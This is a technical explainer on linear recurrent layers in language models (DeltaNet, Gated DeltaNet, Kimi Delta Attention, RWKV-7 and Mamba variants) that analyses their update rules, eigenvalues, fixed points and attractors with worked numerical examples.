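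Let β = 1 in the example. Before k_2 is written, the state is (2, 0), which returns 1.2 for k_2. This is 3.8 below the target of 5, so the update adds 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04), and the new state is (4.28, 3.04). Querying with k_2 now returns exactly 5. Querying with k_1 returns 4.28, which is closer to the correct value of 2 than the additive rule's 5, but still far from it. With β = 1, the delta rule guarantees exact retrieval of the latest association but may damage any earlier one whose key overlaps with the new key.

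The update causes the damage, since the state has enough room to store both values. The state (2, 4.75) would return 2 for k_1 and 5 for k_2, and repeating the two tokens in turn would bring the layer's state steadily closer to it. A text that mentions each fact only once does not provide these repeated updates.

Multiplying out the update gives it the standard form, with a transition matrix and a write:

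S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

If the key k_t has length one, the transition matrix multiplies the part of the state along k_t by 1 − β_t and leaves the part perpendicular to k_t unchanged. It therefore has one eigenvalue equal to 1 − β_t and d_k − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1.

The delta rule can also be derived by treating the state as something the model trains as it reads. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes each update as one step of gradient descent on the error ½ ||S^T k_t − v_t||², with β_t as the learning rate. The additive rule is a gradient step on −(S^T k_t) · v_t, which has no minimum, so this objective does not limit the state's growth.

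### Gates

DeltaNet, the layer built on the delta rule alone, is slow to forget. Each token can erase at most one direction of the state, so clearing a state with 128 key dimensions takes at least 128 tokens. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, call this weak selectivity. Gated DeltaNet solves the problem by multiplying the old state by a gate α_t between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

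S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

A gate near zero clears the whole state in a single token. A gate near one leaves forgetting to the delta rule.

Kimi Delta Attention, which the company Moonshot developed for its Kimi models, has a separate gate for each key dimension, or channel:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

where α_t is now a vector and Diag(α_t) is the matrix with that vector on its diagonal. Each channel corresponds to one row of S, so different rows can forget at different speeds. The gates do not select individual associations, however. Suppose the gate on the first channel is 0.5 and the other is 1. The value stored under k_1 = (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1, and the value stored under k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) also falls, from 5 to 4.1, because k_2 uses both channels.

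Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in small two-layer models on three synthetic tasks: reversing a random sequence, recalling values by their keys, and tracking 64 stacks. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens and learned the reversal and recall tasks faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which has a gate but no delta rule, failed all three tasks in this setup. Being able to correct an existing association, not just fade it, evidently mattered for these tasks.

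*Linear Attention Architectures*, a comparison from 2026, points out a remaining restriction: in Kimi Delta Attention a single number β_t still controls the whole edit. That number sets both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 separates the two:

S_t = (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)^T) Diag(α_t) S_(t-1) + k_t (w_t ⊙ v_t)^T

The erase gate b_t has one entry per key channel, and the write gate w_t has one entry per value channel. If every entry of both gates equals β_t, the rule becomes Kimi Delta Attention, and if all entries of α_t are also equal, it becomes Gated DeltaNet. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 did best overall, and its advantage was clearest in retrieving one of several stored items from a long text.

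### RWKV-7

RWKV is a family of openly developed recurrent language models that moved toward the same kind of update over several versions. RWKV-4 had a vector state with fixed decay rates, RWKV-5 a matrix state, and RWKV-6 decay rates that depend on the input. RWKV-7 adds a version of the delta rule, which Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, write with row vectors. In the notation used here it is

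S_t = (Diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_t^T) S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

The vector w_t contains the decay factors, and a_t contains a separate step size for each channel. Unlike the Kimi and DeltaNet layers, RWKV-7 can erase at one key and write at another. It computes the removal key κ_t from the same projection as the write key k_t, but rescales the channels of κ_t by learned factors and then normalizes it to length one.

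The decay factors in RWKV-7 stay between about 0.545 and 1, a range chosen for stable training. A channel can therefore lose at most about 45 per cent of its content to decay in one token, but ten tokens at the fastest rate leave about 0.2 per cent. The subtraction in the transition matrix can make an eigenvalue negative, as low as about 0.545 − 1 = −0.45. Peng and colleagues excluded lower values because their large models had trained unstably with them.

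### From a differential equation to a recurrence

State-space models come from control theory, where engineers describe a system by a state h that changes continuously in time:

dh/dt = A h + B x, y = C^T h

The matrix A sets how the state evolves on its own, B how the input x enters, and C how the output y depends on the state. Text arrives in separate tokens, so the model has to turn this equation into an update from one token to the next. This is discretisation. Over a time step of length Δ with constant A and B, the exact solution is

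h(t + Δ) = e^(ΔA) h(t) + (integral from 0 to Δ of e^((Δ−s)A) B x(t + s) ds)

The first term is the old state multiplied by a transition matrix. The integral is the write, and it depends on the input between tokens. That input is undefined, so the designer has to assume one. If the input is held constant over the step (a zero-order hold), the integral becomes A^(−1) (e^(ΔA) − I) B x. A cruder method takes the integrand at the end of the step, where the exponential is 1, and multiplies it by Δ, which gives ΔBx.

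The released code for Mamba, a language model architecture from 2023, uses the cruder version, although the Mamba paper gave the zero-order hold. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this mismatch, calls the version in the code exponential-Euler, and derives it from the differential equation. For a one-number state with A = −1 and B = 1, the two methods nearly agree on short steps. When Δ = 0.1, the zero-order hold adds 0.095x to the state and exponential-Euler adds 0.1x. When Δ = 1, they add 0.63x and x. The difference matters little in practice, because Δ does not measure real time in a text and training adjusts the other weights to suit it.

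If A is negative, the exponential in the transition keeps the state stable, because e^(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1 for every positive Δ. Forward Euler, the simplest discretisation, would use I + ΔA instead. With A = −1 and Δ = 3, this gives a factor of −2 and the state would grow without bound, while the exponential gives e^(−3) ≈ 0.05.

### Selectivity in Mamba

Earlier state-space models such as S4 kept Δ, A, B and C the same for every token, so they treated an important word and a filler word alike. Mamba computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from the current token:

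h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t, y_t = C_t^T h_t

This input dependence makes the model "selective". With A = −1, a token that produces Δ_t = 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the state in place and adds its own content with a weight of 0.01, while a token that produces Δ_t = 3 leaves 5 per cent and adds its content with a weight of 3. Δ_t therefore determines both how much the layer forgets and how much it writes. Bouhadjar and colleagues call this complementary gating and contrast it with gated linear attention, in which the two are independent.

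In the original Mamba, each input channel has its own state of N numbers, and A is diagonal with a different entry for each number. Placing these states side by side as columns gives a matrix S in which every entry decays at its own rate. Strictly, this does not fit the form S_t = A_t S_(t-1) + (write at t), because each column of S has its own transition matrix.

### Mamba-2 and the link to attention

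Mamba-2 does fit the form. Like most attention layers, its layers consist of several heads, which are copies of the same operation that run side by side with their own states. Within a head, one number α_t = e^(Δ_t A) multiplies the whole state:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t^T, y_t = S_t^T C_t

This is linear attention with a gate. B_t acts as the key, x_t as the value and C_t as the query. Writing out the recurrence with those names gives

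o_t = sum over i ≤ t of (α_(i+1) ⋯ α_t) Δ_i (q_t · k_i) v_i

where the product of gates is 1 for i = t. The output is a weighted sum over all earlier tokens, as in attention. The developers of Mamba-2 called this correspondence state space duality, because the same layer can run as a recurrence or as one large masked matrix product. If every α and every Δ is 1, the formula is exactly the additive form of linear attention.

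Unlike in softmax attention, each token's weight is also multiplied by the gates of all the tokens after it. If every gate is 0.9, a token ten positions back has 35 per cent of the weight it would have at the current position, however well its key matches the query. The weights can also be negative, and they do not add up to one, so a strong match does not reduce the weight of other tokens.

### Rotations in Mamba-3

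S4 used complex numbers in its transition matrix. Mamba reduced the matrix to a diagonal of real numbers, and Mamba-2 reduced it to one real number per head. These simplifications made the layers faster but left them with only positive real eigenvalues, which cannot keep track of odd and even counts. Mamba-3 brings the complex numbers back in the form of rotations. Its transition matrix is

A_t = α_t R_t

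where R_t rotates the key dimensions in pairs, through angles that depend on the current token. Each pair has the eigenvalues α_t e^(iθ) and α_t e^(−iθ), with θ as that pair's angle.

The software does not actually rotate the state. Lahoti and colleagues show that the outputs are the same if the layer keeps a different matrix, G_t = (R_t ⋯ R_1)^(−1) S_t, and rotates the keys and queries instead:

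G_t = α_t G_(t-1) + (R_t ⋯ R_1)^(−1) (write at t)

This avoids rotating a large matrix at every token, but it could mislead anyone who copies the state out of the program's memory. When one token repeats, S_t can converge while G_t keeps rotating.

Mamba-3 also changes the write. It approximates the integral from both ends of the time step, so the write mixes the current token's content with the previous token's:

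(1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t R_t k_(t-1) v_(t-1)^T + λ_t Δ_t k_t v_t^T

with λ_t between 0 and 1. At λ_t = 1 this is Mamba-2's write. A further variant replaces each outer product with a sum of several, four in the main experiments, which uses the hardware better without enlarging the state. With 1.5 billion parameters, the basic Mamba-3 scored 0.6 percentage points above Gated DeltaNet on average across standard language tests, and the variant added another 1.2.

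### The updates side by side

The table gives each rule for a single head and writes Mamba's B, x and C as k, v and q. It assumes that keys in the delta-rule layers have length one and that gates stay in their usual ranges.

| Layer | Transition matrix A_t | Write | Possible eigenvalues of A_t | Size of state per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | φ(k_t) v_t^T | all 1 | features × d_v, plus the normaliser |
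| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_t^T | β_t k_t v_t^T | 1 and 1 − β_t | d_k × d_v |
| Mamba | a separate diagonal matrix e^(Δ_t A) for each column | Δ_t k_t v_t^T, with a separate Δ_t for each column | real, 0 to 1 | N for each channel |
| Mamba-2 | α_t I | Δ_t k_t v_t^T | all α_t, 0 to 1 | d_k × d_v |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) | β_t k_t v_t^T | α_t and α_t (1 − β_t) | d_k × d_v |
| RWKV-7 | Diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_t^T | k_t v_t^T | real, −0.45 to 1 | 64 × 64 |
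| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(α_t) | β_t k_t v_t^T | real, 0 to 1 | 128 × 128 in released models |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k_t (b_t ⊙ k_t)^T) Diag(α_t) | k_t (w_t ⊙ v_t)^T | real, 0 to 1 | d_k × d_v |
| Mamba-3 | α_t R_t | current and previous outer products | complex pairs of magnitude α_t | d_k × d_v |

In every row except Mamba's, the transition matrix A_t acts on each column of S separately and in the same way. For a 128 × 128 state, the Jacobian's 16,384 eigenvalues are therefore the 128 eigenvalues of A_t, each repeated 128 times. An analyst can compute them from the 128 × 128 matrix A_t instead of the full 16,384 × 16,384 Jacobian.

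The real eigenvalues of Kimi Delta Attention are not obvious, because its transition matrix is not symmetric. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, prove the point by a change of coordinates. If all the gates are positive, (I − β k k^T) Diag(α) has the same eigenvalues as

Diag(α)^(1/2) (I − β k k^T) Diag(α)^(1/2)

which is symmetric, and symmetric real matrices have only real eigenvalues. With negative gates the square root is no longer real and the proof fails. Siems and colleagues used this in a modified layer with gates from −1 to 1 and β up to 2, whose transition matrix can have one complex pair. In language modelling it performed about as well as the original.

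The table describes one token at a time. Over several tokens the transition matrices multiply, and their product can behave in ways that no single matrix does. For example, two reflections along different directions combine into a rotation, although each reflection has only real eigenvalues.

Comparisons of these layers' quality are less certain than the algebra. The Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet-2 papers each report that their own layer outperformed competing layers, both using models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Large released models mostly use the simpler gated delta rules. Siems and colleagues list the Qwen team among users of Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot, Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI among users of Kimi Delta Attention.

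### The size of the state in Kimi K3

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention with 96 heads each, and the other 24 use softmax attention. The number of entries in the recurrent state is

128 × 128 = 16,384 per head

16,384 × 96 = 1,572,864 per layer

1,572,864 × 69 = 108,527,616 in total

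This agrees with the memory use given in *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. The guide lists about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight graphics processors, which is what 108.5 million four-byte numbers take up when split evenly across the eight.

An ordinary key-value cache with the same heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each per head for every token, or 24,576 numbers per token in each layer. At 100,000 tokens, the cache would hold 2.46 billion numbers per layer, over 1,500 times as many as the recurrent state. The cache is smaller than the recurrent state only for sequences shorter than 64 tokens.

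K3's own softmax layers, however, use a compressed cache. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* implies that this cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer, so it becomes larger than a recurrent layer's state only after about 2,700 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it holds 57.6 million numbers per layer, about 37 times the recurrent state, and 1.38 billion across all 24 layers. K3 as a whole therefore has no fixed-size state, and at this length most of what it stores is still in the growing cache. The same is true of K3.1 Pro, the version from November 2026. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it keeps all 69 recurrent layers and changes only how the other 24 select earlier tokens.

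Even the recurrent part of K3 is far larger than Sussillo and Barak's network of 1,000 units. K3 has 6,624 recurrent heads, and each head's state holds about 16 times as many numbers as that network has units.

### What the state equation leaves out

In a language model's recurrent layer, some operations other than the S_t update also carry information between tokens. Strictly, that information is part of the recurrent state too.

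**Short convolutions.** In Kimi Delta Attention, queries, keys and values each pass through a short convolution, which replaces every entry with a weighted sum of its values at the latest few tokens. In K3 the window is four tokens, so each layer has to store the convolution inputs from the previous three. This adds 110,592 numbers per layer, about 7 per cent of the size of S. Each input is dropped after three more tokens, so the convolutions have no long-term memory. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, removing them raised perplexity slightly, from 5.65 to 5.70. RWKV-7 mixes each token's input with the previous one for a similar purpose. Mamba-3 has no separate convolution because its write already includes the previous token.

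**Normalisation of keys.** Kimi Delta Attention scales each query and key to length one, and the eigenvalues in the table depend on this. With β = 1 and a key of length 2, the eigenvalue along the key would be 1 − 4 = −3, and repeating the same token would make the state grow without bound.

**Normalisation and gating of the output.** The layer divides the vector that a head reads from S_t by the root mean square of that vector's entries, so doubling every entry of S_t leaves the normalised output unchanged. A state can therefore keep growing while the output stays the same, or keep shrinking with no visible effect until rounding errors or new writes dominate. The layer then multiplies the normalised vector by an output gate that depends on the current token.

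The feed-forward layers between the recurrent layers process each token separately, so they have no recurrent state. They still affect the dynamics because they are nonlinear and the next recurrent layer computes its keys, values and gates from their output. A change in the state of layer 1 alters what that layer adds to the residual stream, which can change the transition matrix of layer 2 at the same token. The network's update as a whole is therefore nonlinear, even though each recurrent layer's update is linear for given inputs.

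## Fixed points of a single layer

For a single linear recurrent layer, algebra replaces the numerical search for fixed points. Suppose the layer receives the same input vector at every token, as a model's first layer does when a text repeats one word. Once the short convolution has filled up, the key, value and gates stop changing as well, and the update becomes

S_t = A S_(t-1) + W

with a constant transition matrix A and a constant write W. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Its fixed points solve (I − A) S = W.

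Such a layer cannot have two isolated attractors. If S and S′ are both fixed points, then for every number c

A (cS + (1 − c)S′) + W = c(AS + W) + (1 − c)(AS′ + W) = cS + (1 − c)S′

so every state on the straight line through S and S′ is a fixed point too. The proof also covers the original Mamba, whose decay factors multiply the state entry by entry. Several steps in a row make up an affine map as well, which rules out an isolated cycle next to a fixed point.

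If no eigenvalue of A equals one, there is a single fixed point, (I − A)^(−1) W, and it attracts every state if all the eigenvalues have magnitude below one. If A has an eigenvalue of one, it leaves part of the state unchanged. Fixed points then exist only if the write adds nothing to that part, and they form an affine subspace.

Stability is also the same everywhere. Two runs with the same input and different starting states differ after t tokens by A^t times their initial difference, because W cancels. A is the Jacobian at every state, whereas in a nonlinear network the analyst has to compute a new Jacobian at each fixed point.

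### Linear attention does not settle

In plain linear attention, A is the identity. If the value is zero, the layer writes nothing and every state is a fixed point. With any other constant write,

S_t = S_0 + t k v^T

and the state grows linearly without reaching a fixed point. The state can also grow on varied input. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Variational Linear Attention*, measured a state norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of about 1,600 after 1,000 tokens.

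The output can converge even though the state does not. With a normaliser, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to t, and their ratio slowly approaches v. If 100 earlier tokens match the query as well as the repeated token does, their share of the total weight after t repetitions is 100/(100 + t), which is half after 100 repetitions and a tenth after 900. An exponential decay that halved their share every 100 repetitions would leave 0.2 per cent after 900.

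In a real program, rounding eventually stops the growth. Suppose an entry increases by 1 at every token and the program stores it in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks. The entry gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down to 256. With 32-bit numbers, it gets stuck at about 16.8 million. More generally, *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all eigenvalues of A are real and non-negative, the rounded state stops changing after enough repetitions of a token, whether the exact state converges or grows forever. A simulated state that stops changing is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point, and solving (I − A) S = W is a better test.

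### The delta rule's continuous attractor

With a constant key k of length one, the delta rule is

S_t = S_(t-1) + β k (v − S_(t-1)^T k)^T

The state S stops changing exactly when S^T k = v, so any state that returns the value v for the current key k is a fixed point, whatever else it contains. This condition is d_v linear equations in the d_k d_v entries of S, so the fixed points form an affine subspace of dimension (d_k − 1) d_v.

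This subspace is very large. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model whose recurrent heads each have a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. For a pure delta rule of that size, the subspace would have 127 × 128 = 16,256 dimensions, compared with one dimension for the attractor in the sentiment networks.

To see whether the subspace attracts, let e_t = v − S_t^T k be the error in the value that the state returns for k. Then

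e_t = (1 − β) e_(t-1)

while the part of the state perpendicular to k does not change. The behaviour depends on β:

- Between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily.
- At 1, it disappears in a single step. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, show that this step is an orthogonal projection, so it makes the smallest change to the state that gives k the right value.
- Between 1 and 2, the update overshoots, and the error changes sign at every token as it shrinks.
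- At 2, the error changes sign forever without shrinking, and the state alternates between two mirror images on either side of the subspace.
- Above 2, the error grows.

*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi et al., 2026) gives the corresponding stability condition for a related rule. For the delta rule with a key of any length, the condition is 0 < β ||k||² < 2. The standard Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, though *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) notes that designers can extend the range to 2.

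The overshoot comes from the step size. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) derives the delta rule by applying forward Euler to a differential equation in which the state moves continuously down the gradient of the squared error. Under that equation, the error decays smoothly and never changes sign.

For β between 0 and 2, the subspace is therefore an exact continuous attractor. It is much less fragile than the line and ring attractors that Ságodi and colleagues examined in models from theoretical neuroscience, because almost any parameter change destroys those attractors. In DeltaNet, the weights determine k, v and β, but I − β k k^T has d_k − 1 eigenvalues of exactly one for any key, so changing the weights moves the attractor without destroying it. The form of the update guarantees this attractor, so training does not have to find it.

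A position on the attractor encodes the content of the state that cannot be retrieved with k. Repeating the token does not change this content, which makes the layer a good memory, but errors in the content also persist, such as a small change to a stored value from rounding.

Hartl and colleagues' KronLSTM layer has an even larger continuous attractor when its forget gate is one. Each token corrects only one number, the strength of the state's link between the current key and the current value. A constant input therefore imposes one equation instead of d_v, leaving a 128 × 128 state with 16,383 neutral dimensions.

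### Adding a gate

Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by α, which is below one:

S_t = α (I − β k k^T) S_(t-1) + β k v^T

All the eigenvalues are now below one in magnitude, so the layer has exactly one fixed point. Substituting S = c k v^T gives c = α(1 − β)c + β, and therefore

S_fix = c k v^T, with c = β / (1 − α + αβ)

For α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, c is about 0.99, so the state returns about 99 per cent of the right value for k. The shortfall arises because the gate keeps shrinking the stored value while the delta rule keeps correcting it.

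The approach to this point has two speeds. Any state can be written as

S = c k v^T + (deviation along k) + N

where N is the part that k cannot read, so N^T k = 0. Each token multiplies the deviation along k by α(1 − β) and multiplies N by α:

| α | β | c | Time constant along k (tokens) | Time constant of N (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 1.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 1.4 | 99.5 |
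| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.4 | 999.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.503 | 50 | 99.5 |

In the second row, the state reaches the subspace S^T k = cv within a few tokens and then drifts along it for hundreds. The continuous attractor has become a slow manifold, as one would expect from Ságodi and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem requires a bounded set and so does not apply to this unbounded subspace. The drift per token is (1 − α) times the size of N, so a state that holds more drifts faster. In the last row, the two time constants differ only by a factor of two, which is too little to usefully separate fast and slow directions.

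The fixed point c k v^T depends only on the repeated token, so it contains no information about earlier text. The three-bit memory network, by contrast, stored its memory by settling into one of eight attractors. A gated linear layer has a single attractor and retains information about earlier text only while its state is still converging to it. The layer's time constants and slow directions therefore reveal much more about its memory than its fixed points do.

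Kimi Delta Attention has a separate gate α_i for each key channel, and this distorts the fixed point. Solving the same equation gives S_fix = u v^T, where

u_i = s k_i / (1 − α_i), with s = β / (1 + β (sum over i of α_i k_i² / (1 − α_i)))

Channels that decay slowly accumulate disproportionately. With the key (0.6, 0.8), β = 0.5, and gates of 0.99 and 0.9, u is about (1.38, 0.18) after many repetitions, which points almost entirely along the slower channel. The original key still retrieves 98 per cent of v, but a query along the first channel alone retrieves 138 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the state were k v^T. A long run of identical tokens can change what other queries retrieve, even when the repeated key still retrieves nearly all of its value.

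### Mamba's fixed point and half-life

In Mamba, each entry of the state decays at its own rate a. For one entry,

h_t = e^(−aΔ) h_(t-1) + ΔBx

h_fix = ΔBx / (1 − e^(−aΔ))

The distance from the fixed point halves every ln 2/(aΔ) tokens. With a = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this half-life is about 69 tokens. Another entry of the same state with a = 16 has a half-life of about 4.3 tokens.

When Δ is small, the fixed point is close to Bx/a and barely depends on Δ, so reducing Δ further mainly slows the approach to it. As Δ nears zero, the decay factor goes to one and the write goes to zero, so every state is nearly a fixed point. In gated linear attention, where forgetting and writing are independent, the fixed point for a constant scalar gate α is k v^T/(1 − α). A token with α = 0.999 and a full-strength write would drive the state toward 1,000 times a single write.

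The choice of discretisation matters more for large steps. Under a zero-order hold, the fixed point is exactly Bx/a for every Δ. Mamba's released code uses the simpler input term ΔBx, so with a = 1 and Δ = 3 its fixed point is 3.16Bx instead of Bx. In this version, large steps therefore clear the old state and also raise the fixed point.

Mamba-2 uses one decay factor for the whole head, so the state moves toward its fixed point in a straight line. Mamba-3 adds a rotation, which turns the path into a spiral. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) shows that each pair of rotating dimensions behaves like a damped spring that swings back and forth as it comes to rest. With a decay factor of 0.99 and a rotation of 0.1 radians per token, the state circles its fixed point about once every 63 tokens, and its distance from that point roughly halves with each turn.

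Rotation also brings the fixed point closer to zero. For a rotation angle θ and a write of size w in one pair of dimensions, the size of the fixed point is

w / |1 − αe^(iθ)|

Without rotation, α = 0.99 gives 100w. With a rotation of 0.1 radians per token, it gives only about 10w, because new writes no longer line up with the old content. Liang and Song observed a similar effect on real text. When they removed the rotations from pretrained Mamba-3 models, the retained state and the incoming writes became more aligned, and the states grew larger.

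### Gates that depend on the old state

A small change to the one-number network is enough to produce two attractors. Let

h_t = g h_(t-1) + 1

where the gate g is 0.5 if h_(t-1) is below 5 and 0.9 otherwise. States below 5 go to 2, and the rest go to 10. The input is the same in both cases, but the two groups of states have different gates. In Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, the current input alone determines the gate, so every state has the same one.

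The gates of LSTMs and GRUs depend on the previous state. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019) analyzed small GRUs without input. A single unit can have two stable states separated by an unstable one. With two units, they found stable cycles and as many as 11 fixed points, an arrangement that can represent five discrete states. They found approximations to a line attractor, but no exact one. DeltaNet, by contrast, can have exact continuous attractors but not several discrete ones.

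Not every gate that depends on the state creates new attractors. A GRU's update is

h_t = (1 − z) ⊙ g(h_(t-1)) + z ⊙ h_(t-1)

where z is the update gate and g(h) is a candidate state. Setting h_t = h_(t-1) = h gives (1 − z) ⊙ (g(h) − h) = 0. Since z is always below one, the fixed points satisfy h = g(h) and z drops out. Jordan and colleagues conclude that the update gate changes only the speed of the dynamics. Multiple attractors come from the candidate g, which contains a tanh function and a second gate, the reset gate. For a single unit with g(h) = tanh(2h), the attractors are at about 0.96 and −0.96, with an unstable fixed point at zero. The reset gate can matter too. In an analysis of large random GRUs, *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) shows that a strong enough reset gate can create nonzero fixed points while the zero state remains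 stable.

Discrete attractors let a network correct errors. If noise slightly shifts one of the eight memories in the three-bit network, the dynamics pull it back. A DeltaNet layer could store the same three bits as values under three perpendicular keys, but it would not correct a shift in one of those values unless a later token wrote that bit again.

### Layers that still need a numerical search

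The argument against isolated attractors does not cover some newer recurrent layers, whose updates are nonlinear in the state. One is the sLSTM layer of xLSTM, which combines linear and nonlinear recurrent layers. Grazzi and colleagues contrast sLSTM with linear layers because it can follow the states of any finite-state machine, and they note that nonlinear layers are hard to run in parallel.

Researchers have since made progress on that obstacle. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the states in a sequence as the unknowns of one large system of nonlinear equations and solves it with Newton's method. Each Newton step reduces the system to a linear recurrence, which a program can compute in parallel. The dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) shows that the number of sequential steps can grow as slowly as (log T)² for a sequence of T tokens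 if the recurrence is "predictable", which roughly means that small disturbances do not grow. *M²RNN* (2026) gives a nonlinear network a matrix-valued state and argues that LSTMs and GRUs lag behind in language modelling largely because their states are small, not because they are nonlinear.

TTT, Titans and Atlas form another group, which Bouhadjar and colleagues list as layers with more complex state updates. In some versions, the state is the weights of a small multi-layer network. The gradient that updates those weights is nonlinear in them, so several isolated fixed points are possible.

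The standard search applies to all of these layers, but it takes more computation than it did in older networks. For a 128 × 128 state with a nonlinear update, the Jacobian is 16,384 × 16,384 and cannot always be reduced to a 128 × 128 matrix.

"Fixed-Point RNNs" use the term in a different sense. Movahedi, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed-Point RNNs*, want a layer with a dense transition matrix, which is expensive to compute in parallel. They run a cheaper layer with a diagonal matrix over the whole sequence, feed its states back in as an extra input, and repeat until the states no longer change. With Λ for the diagonal matrix and Q for an invertible mixing matrix, the final states satisfy

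h_t = Q^(−1) Λ h_(t-1) + Bx_t

which is the dense layer they wanted. The iteration runs over depth and converges to an entire sequence of states. Within that sequence, the state still changes from token to token, so this fixed point is a way of computing the layer and does not describe where its memory comes to rest.

### Repeated phrases and changing input

The same algebra works for a repeated phrase, because one pass through the phrase is a chain of affine maps, which is itself an affine map. The state at the end of each pass therefore also has one fixed point, a flat subspace of them or none. Suppose two tokens whose keys overlap by 0.6 alternate in a DeltaNet layer with β = 1. Each round reduces the error on the first key to 0.6² = 36 per cent of its previous value, and the state converges to one that returns both values correctly. Zou and colleagues identify this as the Kaczmarz method,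 a classical way of solving linear equations by projecting onto one equation at a time.

Stability under each token separately does not always guarantee stability under the phrase. Gated DeltaNet-2 can fail in this way, because its erase gate makes the layer read old content along one direction and remove it along another. Consider two tokens that write nothing and have a decay gate of 0.99 on every channel:

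| Token | Key | Erase gate |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Second | (0.86, 0.51) | (0.438, 0.985) |

Repeating either token gives eigenvalues of 0.99 and about 0.42, and the state decays to zero. If the tokens alternate, almost every starting state eventually grows by 4.8 per cent per pair of tokens. After 1,000 tokens, the state is about ten billion times larger.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, found this kind of growth in training. Three of their eight pretraining runs with sequences of 64,000 tokens failed numerically. When they replayed a sequence that had triggered one of the failures, the state overflowed at token 52,736. They then set every write after the first 64 tokens to zero and left the keys and gates unchanged. The Gated DeltaNet-2 state still grew, so new writes were not responsible. In the same test, the states of Gated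 DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention decayed. Their transition matrices can never increase the norm of the state, so no order of tokens can make old content grow.

When the input is random, the average state can have a fixed point even though individual states keep fluctuating around it. Hartl and colleagues prove this for their Kronecker rule with a fixed step size and inputs drawn independently from one distribution that covers every direction of the state. The average converges to the state with the smallest mean squared error. Text does not consist of independent draws, and its distribution changes with the topic, so in a language model the state with the smallest error would change too.

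## Fixed points and stability of the whole network

When a text repeats one token, only the lowest recurrent layer receives a constant input. The input to the layer above it depends on the lowest layer's state. With W for the write and the layer number in brackets, two layers update as

S_t^(1) = A^(1)(x_t) S_(t-1)^(1) + W^(1)(x_t)

S_t^(2) = A^(2)(x_t, S_t^(1)) S_(t-1)^(2) + W^(2)(x_t, S_t^(1))

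Each layer's update is affine in its own state, but the two-layer system is nonlinear because the lower layer's state sets the coefficients of the upper layer's update. The proof that a single layer cannot have two isolated attractors therefore does not apply to it.

Influence still runs only upward, however. While the model reads a given text, nothing in the upper layer's state reaches the lower layer. In a GRU, by contrast, every unit can affect every other unit at the next step. The Jacobian of the two layers is therefore block-triangular:

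J = [ A^(1), 0 ; C, A^(2) ]

The semicolon separates the rows, and C is the derivative of the new upper state with respect to the old lower state. The eigenvalues of a block-triangular matrix are those of its diagonal blocks, whatever C contains, so an analyst can compute the eigenvalues of the whole network from each head's transition matrix separately. This also holds with the short convolutions. Their stored inputs also come from the layers below and drop out after three tokens, so they add only eigenvalues of zero.

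### Layers settle from the bottom up

Consider two layers with one number each, reading a repeated token:

h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + 1

g_t = a(h_t) g_(t-1) + h_t, with a(h) = h / (1 + h)

The lower layer's state h converges to 2 regardless of the upper layer's state g. As h approaches 2, the upper layer's gate approaches 2/3 and its write approaches 2, so g approaches 2/(1 − 2/3) = 6. If both states start at zero, h is within 0.002 of its fixed point after ten tokens, while g has only reached 5.77.

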